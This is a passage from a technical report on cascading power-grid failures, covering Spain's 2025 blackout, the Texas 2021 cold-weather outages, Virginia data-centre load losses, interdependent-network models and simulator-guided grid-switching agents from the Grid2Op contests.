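At 09:00, according to Rouco, about 35% of the 400 kV network in central and southern Spain was disconnected, and operators had opened most of those lines to hold the voltage down. Reconnecting lines to damp the oscillations therefore undid an earlier remedy for high voltage. An agent cannot know this if its data list a line only as "out of service", so it also needs a record of why operators opened the line.

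The export cuts raised the voltage by lightening the load on the lines, as in the table of the two-line example, and by reducing the reactive power that solar and wind plants absorbed. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, explains that most conventional plants were already running near their minimum output, so the cuts fell on renewables. Spanish rules required these plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their active output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, they would absorb about 0.2 Mvar per megawatt, so an 800 MW cut would remove about 160 Mvar of absorption.

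Maio's *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* reports that the voltage at some points swung by as much as 30 kV from peak to peak during the first oscillation. Operators switched the reactors by hand and disconnected some of them during the low-voltage episodes. By 12:32 only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected. The dips were over in minutes, but the reactors were still disconnected when the voltage began to climb.

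ENTSO-E considers the measures successful at damping the oscillations. EPRI, which worked from the panel's earlier factual report and measurements supplied by Iberdrola, is more sceptical. It estimated that damping was close to zero in the periods it examined, and notes that a protocol for natural oscillations may do little against one that a faulty converter keeps driving. For swings between regions, like the second oscillation, EPRI says that reconnecting lines generally works less well than starting generators whose stabilisers, which adjust a generator's excitation to counter swings, are tuned to the oscillation's frequency. Some Spanish hydroelectric units had disconnected that morning and could start quickly. They could also have helped control the voltage, and EPRI found no explanation in the public reports for why they stayed off. An agent that ranked measures by damping alone would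 have ignored this effect on voltage and preferred the hydroelectric units only if they damped better.

### Ninety seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage had settled below 420 kV, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report. The grid collapsed less than ninety seconds later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
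| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to lose synchronism, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting to France |

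*The Iberian Blackout* calculates that the 500 MW reduction, which involved no fault, removed about 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption because the power factor was fixed. Smaller plants made the problem worse. About 208 MW of distributed wind and solar ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons, and the net demand of local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop panels tripped on high voltage.

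The Granada transformer had been delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar. A model that assumed a power factor of 0.98 would have put the absorption at about 72 Mvar. Some of the difference may come from the transformers and cables between the plants and the grid, but all the absorption affects the grid voltage, whatever its source.

The transformer tripped when the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that the relay acted on the 220 kV side, where the transformer connected to several solar and wind plants. Transformers can correct the voltage on their lower side by changing taps, which alter the ratio between the windings, but EPRI gives typical delays of 10 to 60 seconds before the first change. If the taps are set to give 230 kV when the grid is at 400 kV, a fast rise to 417.9 kV produces about 240 kV on the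 lower side. Operators who monitored only the 400 kV side saw an acceptable voltage until the trip.

Each trip then raised the voltage in two ways. The grid lost the reactive power that the plants had been absorbing, and the lines that had carried their output north and east were more lightly loaded, so they produced more reactive power. The last readings near Badajoz before the second large loss were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, still under Spain's limit of 435 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Because the lowest permitted trip setting was so close to the highest permitted voltage, a forecast that the voltage would stay within limits was little help in predicting whether plants would stay connected.

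Because the direct-current link had been switched to fixed-power mode, it also kept exporting from Spain for three seconds after the other connections were lost, while the peninsula was severely short of generation. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that the change of mode did not reduce the European support Spain received.

### Load shedding that raises the voltage

When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and automatic schemes disconnect blocks of customers to rebalance supply and demand. Disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand in Ohio might have prevented the 2003 cascade, but in Spain in 2025, disconnecting customers raised a voltage that was already too high.

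Most customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting customers removes that absorption. It also reduces the load on the lines that supplied them. If the 600 MW line in the earlier example feeds a city and the scheme sheds half the load, the line goes from absorbing 7 Mvar to producing 94. The higher voltage can trip more generators, which lowers the frequency again and causes more shedding. Spain's defence plan also disconnected pumps at storage plants, and disconnecting such large loads has the same effect.

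*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) shows in simulation that a loss of load can start such a cascade without any generator failing first. The simulation used a standard 39-node test grid in which each plant had an overvoltage relay with a 0.16-second delay. Disconnecting one load caused one plant to trip, and nine more followed.

The effect of the shedding on 28 April is less certain. Bialek includes it in the vicious circle, while EPRI says only that it "may have exacerbated" the overvoltage. It began at 12:33:19, when more than 2.5 GW of generation had already been lost and synchronism was failing, so the grid would probably have collapsed anyway. ENTSO-E's panel found that the schemes worked as designed. But they were designed for low frequency, and their triggers did not check whether the voltage was already too high. An agent with authority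 to shed load would need to check both frequency and voltage. If frequency was low and voltage was high, it might have to connect reactors while shedding load, or choose customers whose disconnection does the least harm. Disconnecting distribution feeders with many solar panels has the further drawback of removing generation along with demand.

### What the security calculations left out

Red Eléctrica calculated each day which conventional plants had to run for voltage control, whatever the market had scheduled. For 28 April it chose ten, three nuclear and seven gas-fired, according to Strategic Energy. One of them, in Andalusia, reported a fault the evening before. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), which sets out the panel's factual report, says another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning Red Eléctrica concluded from security assessments that no replacement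 was necessary for the rest of the day. Spain then had fewer large voltage-controlling generators connected than at any other time recorded in 2025.

Red Eléctrica says these calculations assumed that every plant would follow the rules. Several large generators did not. Their reactive output reached the required value less than 75% of the time, and Spanish rules set no standard for how quickly they had to respond. Some plants had protection relays that tripped below the voltage the plants were supposed to withstand, and some relays tripped with no delay. Operators mostly could not see rooftop solar and other units under 1 MW. A simulator that represents each plant as its permit describes it would have been wrong about all of these.

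Conventional contingency analysis also ignores how fast the voltage changes, because it only compares the settled voltage after a failure with a limit. On 22 April the voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes, passed 440 kV in places and disconnected some grid users. On the morning of the blackout it moved by about 45 kV in five minutes. Rouco points out that the rate of change clearly distinguishes 22, 24 and 28 April from a later, calmer day, while plots of the voltage level do not. An agent could compute that rate from measurements it already receives. According to Enlit, the final report asks operators to allow for rapid voltage changes in planning and in real time.

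It is unclear which calculations Red Eléctrica ran as it switched equipment during the morning. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control, and found no public record of which decision tools the control room had or how they performed. Such tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so operators can take several actions between results. Each action may be safe for the grid as last analysed, but together they produce a grid state that nobody has analysed. An automated agent could wait for a new result after each action, but it would then respond more slowly to an oscillation.

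Better software would not have been enough with the same inputs. EPRI cites the 2023 blackout in Brazil, which cut supply to about 30 million people after a single line tripped. The Brazilian operator had real-time tools, but their models of wind and solar plants were inaccurate, and the operator did not know the grid was at risk.

### What could have prevented the collapse

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. The panel also concluded that Iberia would have fallen out of step with the European grid "even with significantly higher inertia values", as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Inertia is the resistance of heavy rotating machines to changes in speed.

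Rouco and two colleagues at Comillas, a university in Madrid, reconstructed the grid as it stood at 12:30 and calculated how much generation could disconnect before the voltage at one 400 kV substation near Seville rose uncontrollably.

| Case | Margin |
|---|---|
| Grid as it was at 12:30 | 1,268 MW |
| With the plants scheduled for 30 April, including five gas units in Andalusia | 2,758 MW |
| With the line and reactor switching of 12:00 to 12:30 reversed | 2,964 MW |

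The first figure fits the sequence of events well. The Granada and Badajoz losses came to 1,082 MW, within the margin, and the third loss brought the total to 2,010 MW, well past it. Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned the work and supplied the data, and both had an interest in a finding that more conventional plants should have been running. The third case also doesn't show whether the oscillations would have grown, because its margin is calculated from a snapshot and undoing the switching would have brought back the weaker network in which they arose. The gas units look like the better remedy because, by Rouco's account, they also damp the 0.21 hertz oscillation. But they start slowly, so somebody would have had to order them hours earlier. By 12:03, even an agent with an excellent simulator would have had only the faster, worse options left, and perhaps the hydroelectric units.

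Once plants begin to trip, the question becomes whether any control can act before the relays do. Albustami and colleagues model the voltage at the relay of plant *i* after event *j* as

$$v_{ij}(t) = v_i^0 + p_{ij}(t) - \sum_k g_{ik}(t)\,q_k$$

Here *v*ᵢ⁰ is the voltage at relay *i* before the event, *p*ᵢⱼ is the rise the event causes, *q*ₖ is the reactive power that control *k* absorbs, and *g*ᵢₖ is the voltage reduction at the relay per Mvar absorbed, which is zero until the control has had time to respond. An overvoltage relay starts a timer when the voltage reaches its setting and trips when the timer runs out, but it resets if the voltage falls far enough first. The method therefore lets the voltage exceed the setting briefly and calculates the smallest reserve that brings it back down before the relay trips.

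In the 39-node case, the plants absorbed an extra 48 Mvar, which reset the first relay 28 milliseconds before it would have tripped, and none of the ten plants disconnected. Across four test systems and 108 events, with relay delays of 0.16 and 1 second, 1,363 trips occurred without action and none occurred with it during the two seconds studied. One of the systems is a 2,000-node grid built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, though it isn't a model of Spain.

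The fastest devices in the study respond in 20 milliseconds, so for relays that trip sooner, some events could be handled only by preparing beforehand. The study allows 30 seconds for a manually switched reactor, which is too slow for a relay with a one-second delay. The perfect result also assumes that relays reset as soon as the voltage drops below their setting. If they reset only 2% lower, the necessary reserve can change as much as it does with the relay's delay. A small error in the estimated voltage can have just as large an effect. An agent that takes several seconds to decide is too slow to respond during such an event, but it could work out in advance how much reserve to hold at each plant and refuse to reconnect a line until that reserve is available.

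Predicting the cascade also appears feasible. *The Iberian Blackout* computes the voltage at each relay after a proposed event, rather than the transmission voltage that control rooms usually watch. In its tests, the method flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' delay, and no plant it declared safe tripped in that time. Where relay data are missing, the method gives an inconclusive result. On 28 April that result would have been common in the south-west, and an agent could reasonably have treated it as a reason to keep reactors connected.

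### The dispute over causes

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors and assigns no liability. According to the report, the measures against the oscillations raised the voltage but left it within the operational range. Bialek gives more weight to "overlooked interactions" between oscillations and voltage stability, naming them as the direct cause alongside inadequate voltage control. UKERC, a British energy research centre, likewise says that the predefined measures made the high voltage worse. These positions are closer than they sound, because the voltage stayed within the operational range but that range was too wide to protect the plants.

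In its June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica blamed the power plants. It said that generators had failed to absorb the required reactive power, that others had tripped when they should have stayed connected, and that its own reactors and capacitors had worked correctly. It also argued that the accumulated events went far beyond the N-1 criterion. This argument is weaker than the others. The first large loss was a single transformer, and N-1 exists to stop one loss from causing the next, so later trips that followed from it do not count as independent failures. The operator can fairly reply that output was falling and small plants were disconnecting before the Granada transformer tripped, and that no N-1 study would have included relays set contrary to the rules.

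The operator, Red Eléctrica, has a better case on renewables. Solar and wind plants could have controlled voltage, but the rules did not require them to. Red Eléctrica had identified this gap before the blackout and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the requirement, according to UKERC. The regulator, CNMC, has since allowed it to begin authorising renewable plants to control voltage. In April 2026 CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" infringements, and against power companies over alleged "serious" ones.

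## Texas 2021 and Virginia 2024: effects that crossed between systems

The Spanish cascade stayed within the electricity grid, so a sufficiently detailed grid model could have reproduced it. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts also disrupted the gas industry that fuelled the power stations, and then the water supply. In Virginia in July 2024, a fault on one line led data centres to take about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand off the grid, although the grid had not disconnected them. An agent that modelled only the grid would have missed both effects.

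### Texas: power cuts that reached the gas supply

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, an arctic front crossed Texas and generators began to fail. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, written with the federal energy regulator FERC, counts 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states that broke down, lost output or failed to start between 8 and 20 February. For more than two days, ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lacked an average of 34,000 MW of generation, equal to nearly half its record winter demand.

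Shortly before 2 a.m. the grid's frequency dropped from its normal 60 hertz to about 59.3, and it spent 4 minutes and 23 seconds below 59.4 hertz. After nine minutes below that level, protection systems would have begun to disconnect more generators, so the grid was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a probable collapse. ERCOT's operators stopped the fall by ordering local utilities to cut off customers. These cuts peaked at 20,000 MW. Including cuts on the two grids to the north and east, the total was 23,418 MW, the largest controlled cut in US history.

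In Spain, load shedding raised a voltage that was already too high. In Texas it took away fuel, in a loop:

1. The cold stopped generators and froze gas wells.
2. Operators cut off customers to match the remaining generation.
3. Some of those customers were gas wells, processing plants and compressor stations.
4. Less gas reached the gas-fired power stations, and some lost output.
5. Operators had to keep more customers off, or keep them off for longer.

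A little arithmetic shows how much such a loop can matter. Suppose operators are short of 1,000 MW and spread the cuts evenly. If gas equipment makes up 1% of demand, they cut 10 MW of it. If each megawatt of that equipment keeps 50 MW of generation in fuel, another 500 MW of generation stops, the operators cut 500 MW more, and the loop repeats. With an initial shortage *S*, a share *f* of the cuts falling on gas equipment, and *m* megawatts of generation depending on each megawatt of that equipment, the total cut is

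$$D = \frac{S}{1-fm}, \qquad fm<1.$$

Here *fm* is 0.5 and the total is 2,000 MW. If *f* were 2%, each round of cuts would cause an equal new shortage, and the cuts would never end the shortage. If the operators cut no power to gas equipment, 1,000 MW would be enough. The numbers are invented, and a real loop is slower because pipelines store gas, but a simulator of the grid alone would return 1,000 MW in every case.

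The joint inquiry attributed 43.3% of the fall in gas production to freezing and other weather, and 21.5% to loss of power at gas facilities. The second figure includes outages caused by fallen power lines, so the operators' cuts account for only part of it. Exempting the gas facilities from those cuts would have eased the crisis, but frozen wells and generators would still have forced very large power cuts.

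Operators had under five minutes left, too little time to run a gas simulation before cutting demand, and waiting for one would have been worse than cutting blindly. Utilities needed to forecast the effects on gas supply months earlier, when they chose which circuits to cut first. Many gas facilities had never told their utility that they were critical, so the circuits that fed them looked like any others. FERC's *Order RD24-1-000* describes a later standard, EOP-011-4, which requires transmission operators to consider how load shedding affects gas infrastructure. An agent with authority to shed load would benefit more from a label on each circuit listing what it supplies than from a more detailed model of the grid.

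### Loss of water pressure

Burst pipes and power outages lowered the water pressure in several Texas cities. In cities including Austin, Houston and San Antonio, authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. NERC does not say how much of the pressure loss each cause accounted for, so it is unclear how many of these orders would have been unnecessary if the power had stayed on.

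The chain of events was clearer in Denton, north of Dallas. The city lost its gas supply, which left it short of electricity. It then had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations, which led to a shortage of water. An agent managing Denton's power supply that counted only the megawatts it needed to save would have had no reason to treat a pumping station differently from a warehouse. Stopping the pumps also quickly creates other dangers, including pressure waves in the pipes, which the section on water networks covers.

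More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages.

### Virginia: data centres that counted to three

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, causing a permanent fault. Because most faults on overhead lines are brief, the line's automatic controls normally wait a moment and switch it back on. They tried this three times from each end, and the fault recurred each time. The first attempts from the two ends coincided, so the area had six faults in 82 seconds, including the original. Protection cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, as it should, but the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

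Data centres have backup power for such dips, and the designs respond to them differently.

| Backup scheme | Response to a voltage dip | Return to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Supply the computers at once | Automatic, soon after the voltage recovers |
| Flywheel and diesel engine | Flywheel supplies the computers while the engine starts | Usually by hand |
| Dip counter, added to a battery system | Moves the load to backup after a set number of dips, typically three in one minute | By hand |

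A slide in Bauer's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls the last scheme "3 strikes you're out". The scheme makes sense for a single data centre, because repeated dips suggest that the grid supply is about to fail and each dip drains the batteries. But many data centres near the same line experience the same dips and can disconnect from the grid at the same time.

The voltage dips began 0, 0.5, 15.9, 21.3, 76.2 and 81.7 seconds after the first fault. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. Operators had not anticipated the total loss of about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centres.

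Grid models often treat demand as passive. A common form makes it depend only on the present voltage:

$$P(t)=P_0\left(\frac{V(t)}{V_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *P*₀ is the demand at normal voltage *V*₀, and α sets how strongly demand follows voltage. In this model, demand recovers whenever the voltage does, no matter how many dips came before. In the data centres, the third dip had a different effect because a controller had counted the first two. To reproduce this, a model has to track the number of dips in the past minute as part of the system's state, and set demand to zero at the third dip until there is a manual reset.

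This matters for an agent because reconnecting a line is an action it might take. Each attempt looked harmless by itself, causing at worst a dip of a few hundredths of a second. If the controls had delayed the second pair of attempts by 45 seconds and kept the later spacing, no one-minute period would have contained three dips. The margin would have been under half a second in places, and settings vary from site to site, so this delay is not a general solution. The example still supports NERC's advice to consider sensitive loads when setting the timing of automatic reclosing.

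A learned model would also have had difficulty, because most voltage dips come singly and its training data would mainly show demand returning within moments. Even if that data included some repeated dips, a model that received only the last ten seconds of measurements could not have counted the dips over a full minute.

### A larger loss in 2026

The 2024 event did little harm. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and voltage at 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring the voltage down. On 22 July 2026, a line failure in Northern Virginia had a much larger effect. PJM, the regional grid coordinator, reported that data centres first cut their demand by 2,970 MW. The voltage then rose, which caused them to cut another 1,099 MW. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

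The second withdrawal made this a small cascade, with the same link between lost load and rising voltage as in Spain. A forecast that included the data centres' response to the original fault but did not recalculate the voltage afterwards would have missed more than 1,000 MW of lost load. PJM restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes, and the event had no serious effect on the grid. Its size is still concerning, because similar events in the area in July 2024 and February 2025 each involved about 1,500 MW.

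### What NERC has required of large loads

By early December 2026, NERC had no mandatory standard in force for data centres themselves. It had begun by sending alerts to grid companies. One alert, listed in PJM (2025), recommended practices for connecting and studying large loads, and companies had to respond by 28 January 2026. Their responses showed that they generally lacked adequate methods for dealing with computational loads, NERC's term for data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar sites.

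On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, which sets out seven "essential actions". Grid planners should obtain the settings of a site's backup power supplies and of the protection that could disconnect the site, along with the voltage and delay at which it would reconnect. They should model computing equipment separately from cooling, and add the simultaneous loss of several sites to the failures they study. They should also repeat their studies after important changes, such as when a cryptocurrency mine is converted to AI training. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the actions.

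FERC, which can make such standards binding, then ordered NERC to file a first set by 31 December 2026 and a plan for the next by 1 March 2027. It issued the order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), six days before the second Virginia event. NERC's August draft, which Brinckman (2026) summarises in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, has one standard for connection studies and modelling data, another for operating data and communications, and a third for coordinating protection and recording disturbances. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, which NERC expects to include about 86% of US data-centre demand by the end of 2027.

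The drafts passed their final ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

The first set would give an agent better information about data centres but would not stop them from disconnecting. PJM expects NERC to wait until 2027 to add minimum "ride-through" requirements, which define the range of disturbances during which a site must stay connected. In September, PJM (2026) proposed its own limits for voltage and frequency, and rules on how a site's consumption must recover after a fault. Until such rules take effect, an agent has to predict what each site's owner has chosen.

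### The interdependent-network model

Texas and Virginia are single cases, each with its own causes. Network theorists have asked more generally whether coupling two systems makes both more fragile. Buldyrev and colleagues gave the best-known answer in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010.

Their model has two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. A could be power stations and B the computer servers that control them. Each node in A depends on one node in B, and that node depends on it in return. The cascade then runs as follows:

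1. Remove a random share of the nodes in A.
2. Remove the nodes in B that depended on them.
3. In B, keep only the largest group of nodes that still connect to one another. All the others fail.
4. Remove the nodes in A that depended on those, and again keep only A's largest connected group.
5. Repeat until nothing more fails.

For two random networks whose nodes have *k* neighbours on average, the share *x* of nodes still working at the end satisfies

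$$x = p\,(1-e^{-kx})^2,$$

where *p* is the share that survived the initial removal. The term $1-e^{-kx}$ is the chance that a node has at least one neighbour in the working group. It appears squared because a node and its partner must both have one. For a single network, the same equation holds without the square.

With four neighbours per node, the equations give these results.

| Nodes removed at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two coupled networks |
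|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a large connected group until 75% of its nodes are gone, while the coupled pair collapses completely between 38% and 39%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) contrasts this sudden collapse, the model's main result, with the continuous decline of isolated networks.

The second result is that hubs, which are nodes with very many connections, make coupled networks more vulnerable to random failures, although they make a single network more resistant. Hubs are few, so a random failure is unlikely to hit one directly, but in the coupled model a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node does.

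Testing two coupled systems separately can make both look safer than they are. A grid operator and a gas company might each show that its own system can keep working after losing a third of its sites, even though the two systems together could not.

### Why engineers distrust a model without flows

Engineers object that the model tracks connections but not what flows through them. A power station can be part of the largest connected group and still trip because its line is overloaded. When Europe's grid split into three in 2006, all three areas kept running, but a rule that only the largest group survives would have predicted blackouts in two. In the model, extra links inside a network can only help, but the busbar coupling at Landesbergen added a connection and tripped a line.

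The model also leaves out operators and stored reserves. ERCOT's operators saved the Texas grid by cutting demand, but the cuts also disrupted the gas system. In the model, dependence is immediate and total, but a pipeline holds hours of gas and a data centre has batteries and diesel engines. The equation above would also have shown nothing unusual in Virginia, where the data centres disconnected because of a setting, not because their grid connection failed.

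These objections rule out using the model to approve a particular action, since it does not predict megawatts, voltages or minutes. The general warning about separate tests still holds, because it depends only on failures being able to pass in both directions, as they did in Texas. An agent's designers could use a map of dependencies to decide which systems the forecast must include, then use physical simulators to calculate the forecast.

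### Joining separate simulators

Co-simulation runs two or more simulators together and passes results between them. For Texas, a grid simulator would calculate which compressor stations had power and send the list to a gas simulator. The gas simulator would calculate the pressure at each power station and return the fuel available. The grid simulator would then lower the output of the stations short of gas, calculate the new demand cuts, and send an updated list. When the simulators' results at the same instant depend on each other, the simulators have to repeat the exchange until those results agree.

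A coordinating program keeps the simulators' clocks synchronised. In HELICS, an open-source framework built by several US national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore, each simulator requests permission to advance to a certain time. If another simulator sends it new information for an earlier moment, the framework stops it at that moment. Each organisation can therefore keep the simulator it already trusts. GasPowerModels, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, instead puts the equations for gas and electricity into one optimisation problem. Idaho National Laboratory's All Hazards Analysis maps which facilities depend on which others. Such a map can show that a compressor needs a particular substation, but finding out how long the power stations can run without that compressor requires a flow model.

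Differences in time scale make such a combination difficult. The Virginia dips lasted about 50 milliseconds, the counters covered a minute, and the Texas shortage lasted more than two days. Simulating two days in steps of 10 milliseconds takes over 17 million steps, but if the simulators exchange data only once a second, all six dips can fall between exchanges. The usual compromise is to take long steps while little is changing and short ones after a fault. The coordinator must then be programmed in advance with the events in one system that matter to the other.

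Private data is a harder problem. Gas companies and data-centre owners have commercial and security reasons not to share their equipment settings. Co-simulation helps somewhat, because a company can run its own simulator and share only the results at the boundary, such as the pressure at a power station or the demand of a site. The company would still have to agree to take part and provide results quickly enough for an agent waiting to act.

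Some control logic can remain unknown even when everyone cooperates. NERC learned of the dip counters by talking to data-centre owners after the event. If those owners had joined a co-simulation in June 2024 with models that left out the counters, the combined forecast would have been as wrong as the grid model's alone. NERC also reports incidents similar to Virginia's on other grids, involving cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites.

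An agent can partly protect itself by forecasting the worst plausible response. Before reconnecting a faulted line, it could assume that every data centre exposed to another voltage dip will disconnect, recalculate the voltage, remove any sites that might disconnect because of the higher voltage, and calculate again. If the grid remains secure, the agent doesn't need the data centres' private settings. Otherwise it can wait, leave the line out, or ask the owners for them. This test will sometimes block a harmless action, and it covers only responses that someone thought to include. For example, before July 2024 a designer might well have assumed that data centres would reconnect as soon as the voltage recovered.

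## Power-grid agents that search a simulator before switching

A single power-flow calculation would have shown that coupling the busbars at Landesbergen in 2006 was unsafe. Researchers have since built agents that run such calculations for dozens or hundreds of possible switching actions before taking one. Much of this work grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of contests started by the French grid operator RTE and held from 2019 to 2023. On the smallest contest grid, one such agent now keeps the grid running for an average of 98% of a four-week scenario. However, that grid is simulated, and the agents plan with nearly the same simulator that is used to score them.

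### The contests and Grid2Op

Switching connections inside a substation can relieve an overloaded line without paying power stations to change their output, but there are far too many possible arrangements to check by hand. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), which presents the first contest, notes that optimal control methods need more computing time than a control room has. The organisers hoped that reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, could succeed at switching as it had at the game of Go.

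The contests use a simulation framework called Grid2Op, which advances each scenario in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the state of every line, generator and customer load, including how much of each line's limit is in use, along with planned maintenance and forecasts. It can then move equipment between the two busbars of a substation, or open or close a line. Some contests also let it change the output of power stations or use batteries. By default, Grid2Op's *Parameters* allow changes at one substation and to one line per step. Even so, Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), who won the 2022 contest, counted 72,958 possible switching actions on its 118-substation grid in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*.

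A line disconnects automatically after two steps above its limit and stays out for ten steps. In the 2022 contest, a line that exceeded twice its limit disconnected at once. These disconnections can cause cascading overloads. The scenario ends in a blackout if the disconnections isolate customers or generators, or if the power-flow calculation finds no solution.

### How far the agent can trust its own forecast

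Grid2Op's "simulate" function lets an agent test an action before taking it. It applies the action to a forecast of the grid, usually for five minutes ahead, and returns the predicted line loads and whether a blackout follows. If a scenario includes longer forecasts, the agent can chain several calls to test a sequence of actions.

*Observation*, part of Grid2Op's manual, gives several reasons why the real step can differ from the simulated one. Forecasts of demand and generation are imperfect. The function may also deliberately use a different solver from the one that runs the scenario, to represent the gap between any operator's model and the real grid. Even with a perfect forecast, the function can get generator output wrong. Suppose a power station can raise its output by at most 5 MW per step, and its schedule already includes a rise of 2 MW. An agent that requests 5 MW more will get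 only 3 MW, but if it simulates the request on the state after the scheduled rise, the simulated output rises by the full 5 MW.

The size of these errors depends on the scenario's forecasts and solver, so there is no general figure. Dorfer and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the errors matter. The team trained a neural network to propose switches from a shortlist of 2,000 actions, then compared several ways of choosing among its proposals. The test had 520 week-long runs with random line failures.

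| How the agent chose | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Took no action | 19.2% |
| Network's first choice, without simulation | 50.4% |
| Best of all 2,000 actions, simulated on the forecast | 61.1% |
| Best of the network's top 25, simulated on the forecast | 65.3% |
| Search over many steps, with the true future known | 76.9% |

Simulating 25 proposals instead of using the first one raised survival by 15 percentage points, with the same neural network and forecasts. This is the cleanest evidence in the contests that checking an action in a simulator helps. Simulating all 2,000 actions did worse than simulating 25, probably because the action that looks best one step ahead can turn out badly later, and the neural network had learned from searches that went further ahead.

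The last agent could not be used in a control room, because it planned with the scenario's actual future. Its 11.6-point lead comes from both a longer search and a perfect forecast, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Searching from one overloaded grid

Dorfer and colleagues adapted their search from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches.

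In the four-node network from the 2006 case, for example, a wind farm producing 45 MW and a gas plant producing 55 MW, both at node 1, supply a city at node 4. A closed switch joins nodes 2 and 3, so line 1–2 carries 66.7 MW. Suppose its limit is 60 MW, and the other three lines can each carry 90 MW. Over the next few steps, the wind farm's output is forecast to rise to 65 MW and the gas plant's to fall to 35 MW. The rules also forbid a second change at the same substation within half an hour.

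| Action | Highest load at the next step | After the wind rises |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 111% | Line 1–2 trips, then line 1–3, and the city loses supply |
| Put the wind farm and line 1–2 on a separate busbar | 75% | Line 1–2 reaches 108% and trips, which isolates the wind farm |
| Open the switch between nodes 2 and 3 | 83% | Still 83% |

An agent that looked only one step ahead would choose the separate busbar. Line 1–2 would then carry all of the wind farm's output and nothing else, which it can handle at 45 MW but not at 65 MW.

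The search starts by proposing an action at the present state and simulating it. If the grid stays safe, the simulation runs on until some line passes 98% of its limit, and the search adds that state to the tree as a place for the next decision. It then returns to the start and picks the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a)=Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average reward on the branches that began with action *a*, *P* is the probability the neural network assigns to *a*, *N* is the number of times the search has tried *a*, and *c* sets how much the search explores. In this invented example, *c* is 1 and the first 16 simulations gave these values.

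| Action | *N* | *Q* | *P* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Separate busbar | 9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Open the switch | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.84 |

The network favoured the separate busbar, so the search tried it most often at first. Those branches kept ending in blackouts, so the next simulation tries opening the switch. The search follows that branch to its end, tries a further action there, and updates the averages on the way back. It stops when it has used up its budget or found enough branches with long safe stretches. The agent then takes the first action of the branch that kept the grid running longest, and plans again when a line next passes 98%.

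If the forecast misses the rise in wind, the simulation will not show the search why it should reject the separate busbar. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* suggests testing each action under stress, for instance by raising all demand and generation by up to 10%. In this example, that test would favour the wrong action, because the separate busbar leaves more room for a uniform increase. Raising only the wind farm's output would expose the danger, so the designer has to know which forecasts are likely to be wrong.

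Grid2Op also has a separate planning tool, described in Grid2Op's *Simulator*, that lets an agent set its own demand and generation but never disconnects an overloaded line. If the agent did nothing in that tool, line 1–2 would stay at 111% indefinitely and the cascade would never appear. An agent can still use the tool safely if it treats every overload as a failure.

### The Karlsruhe results

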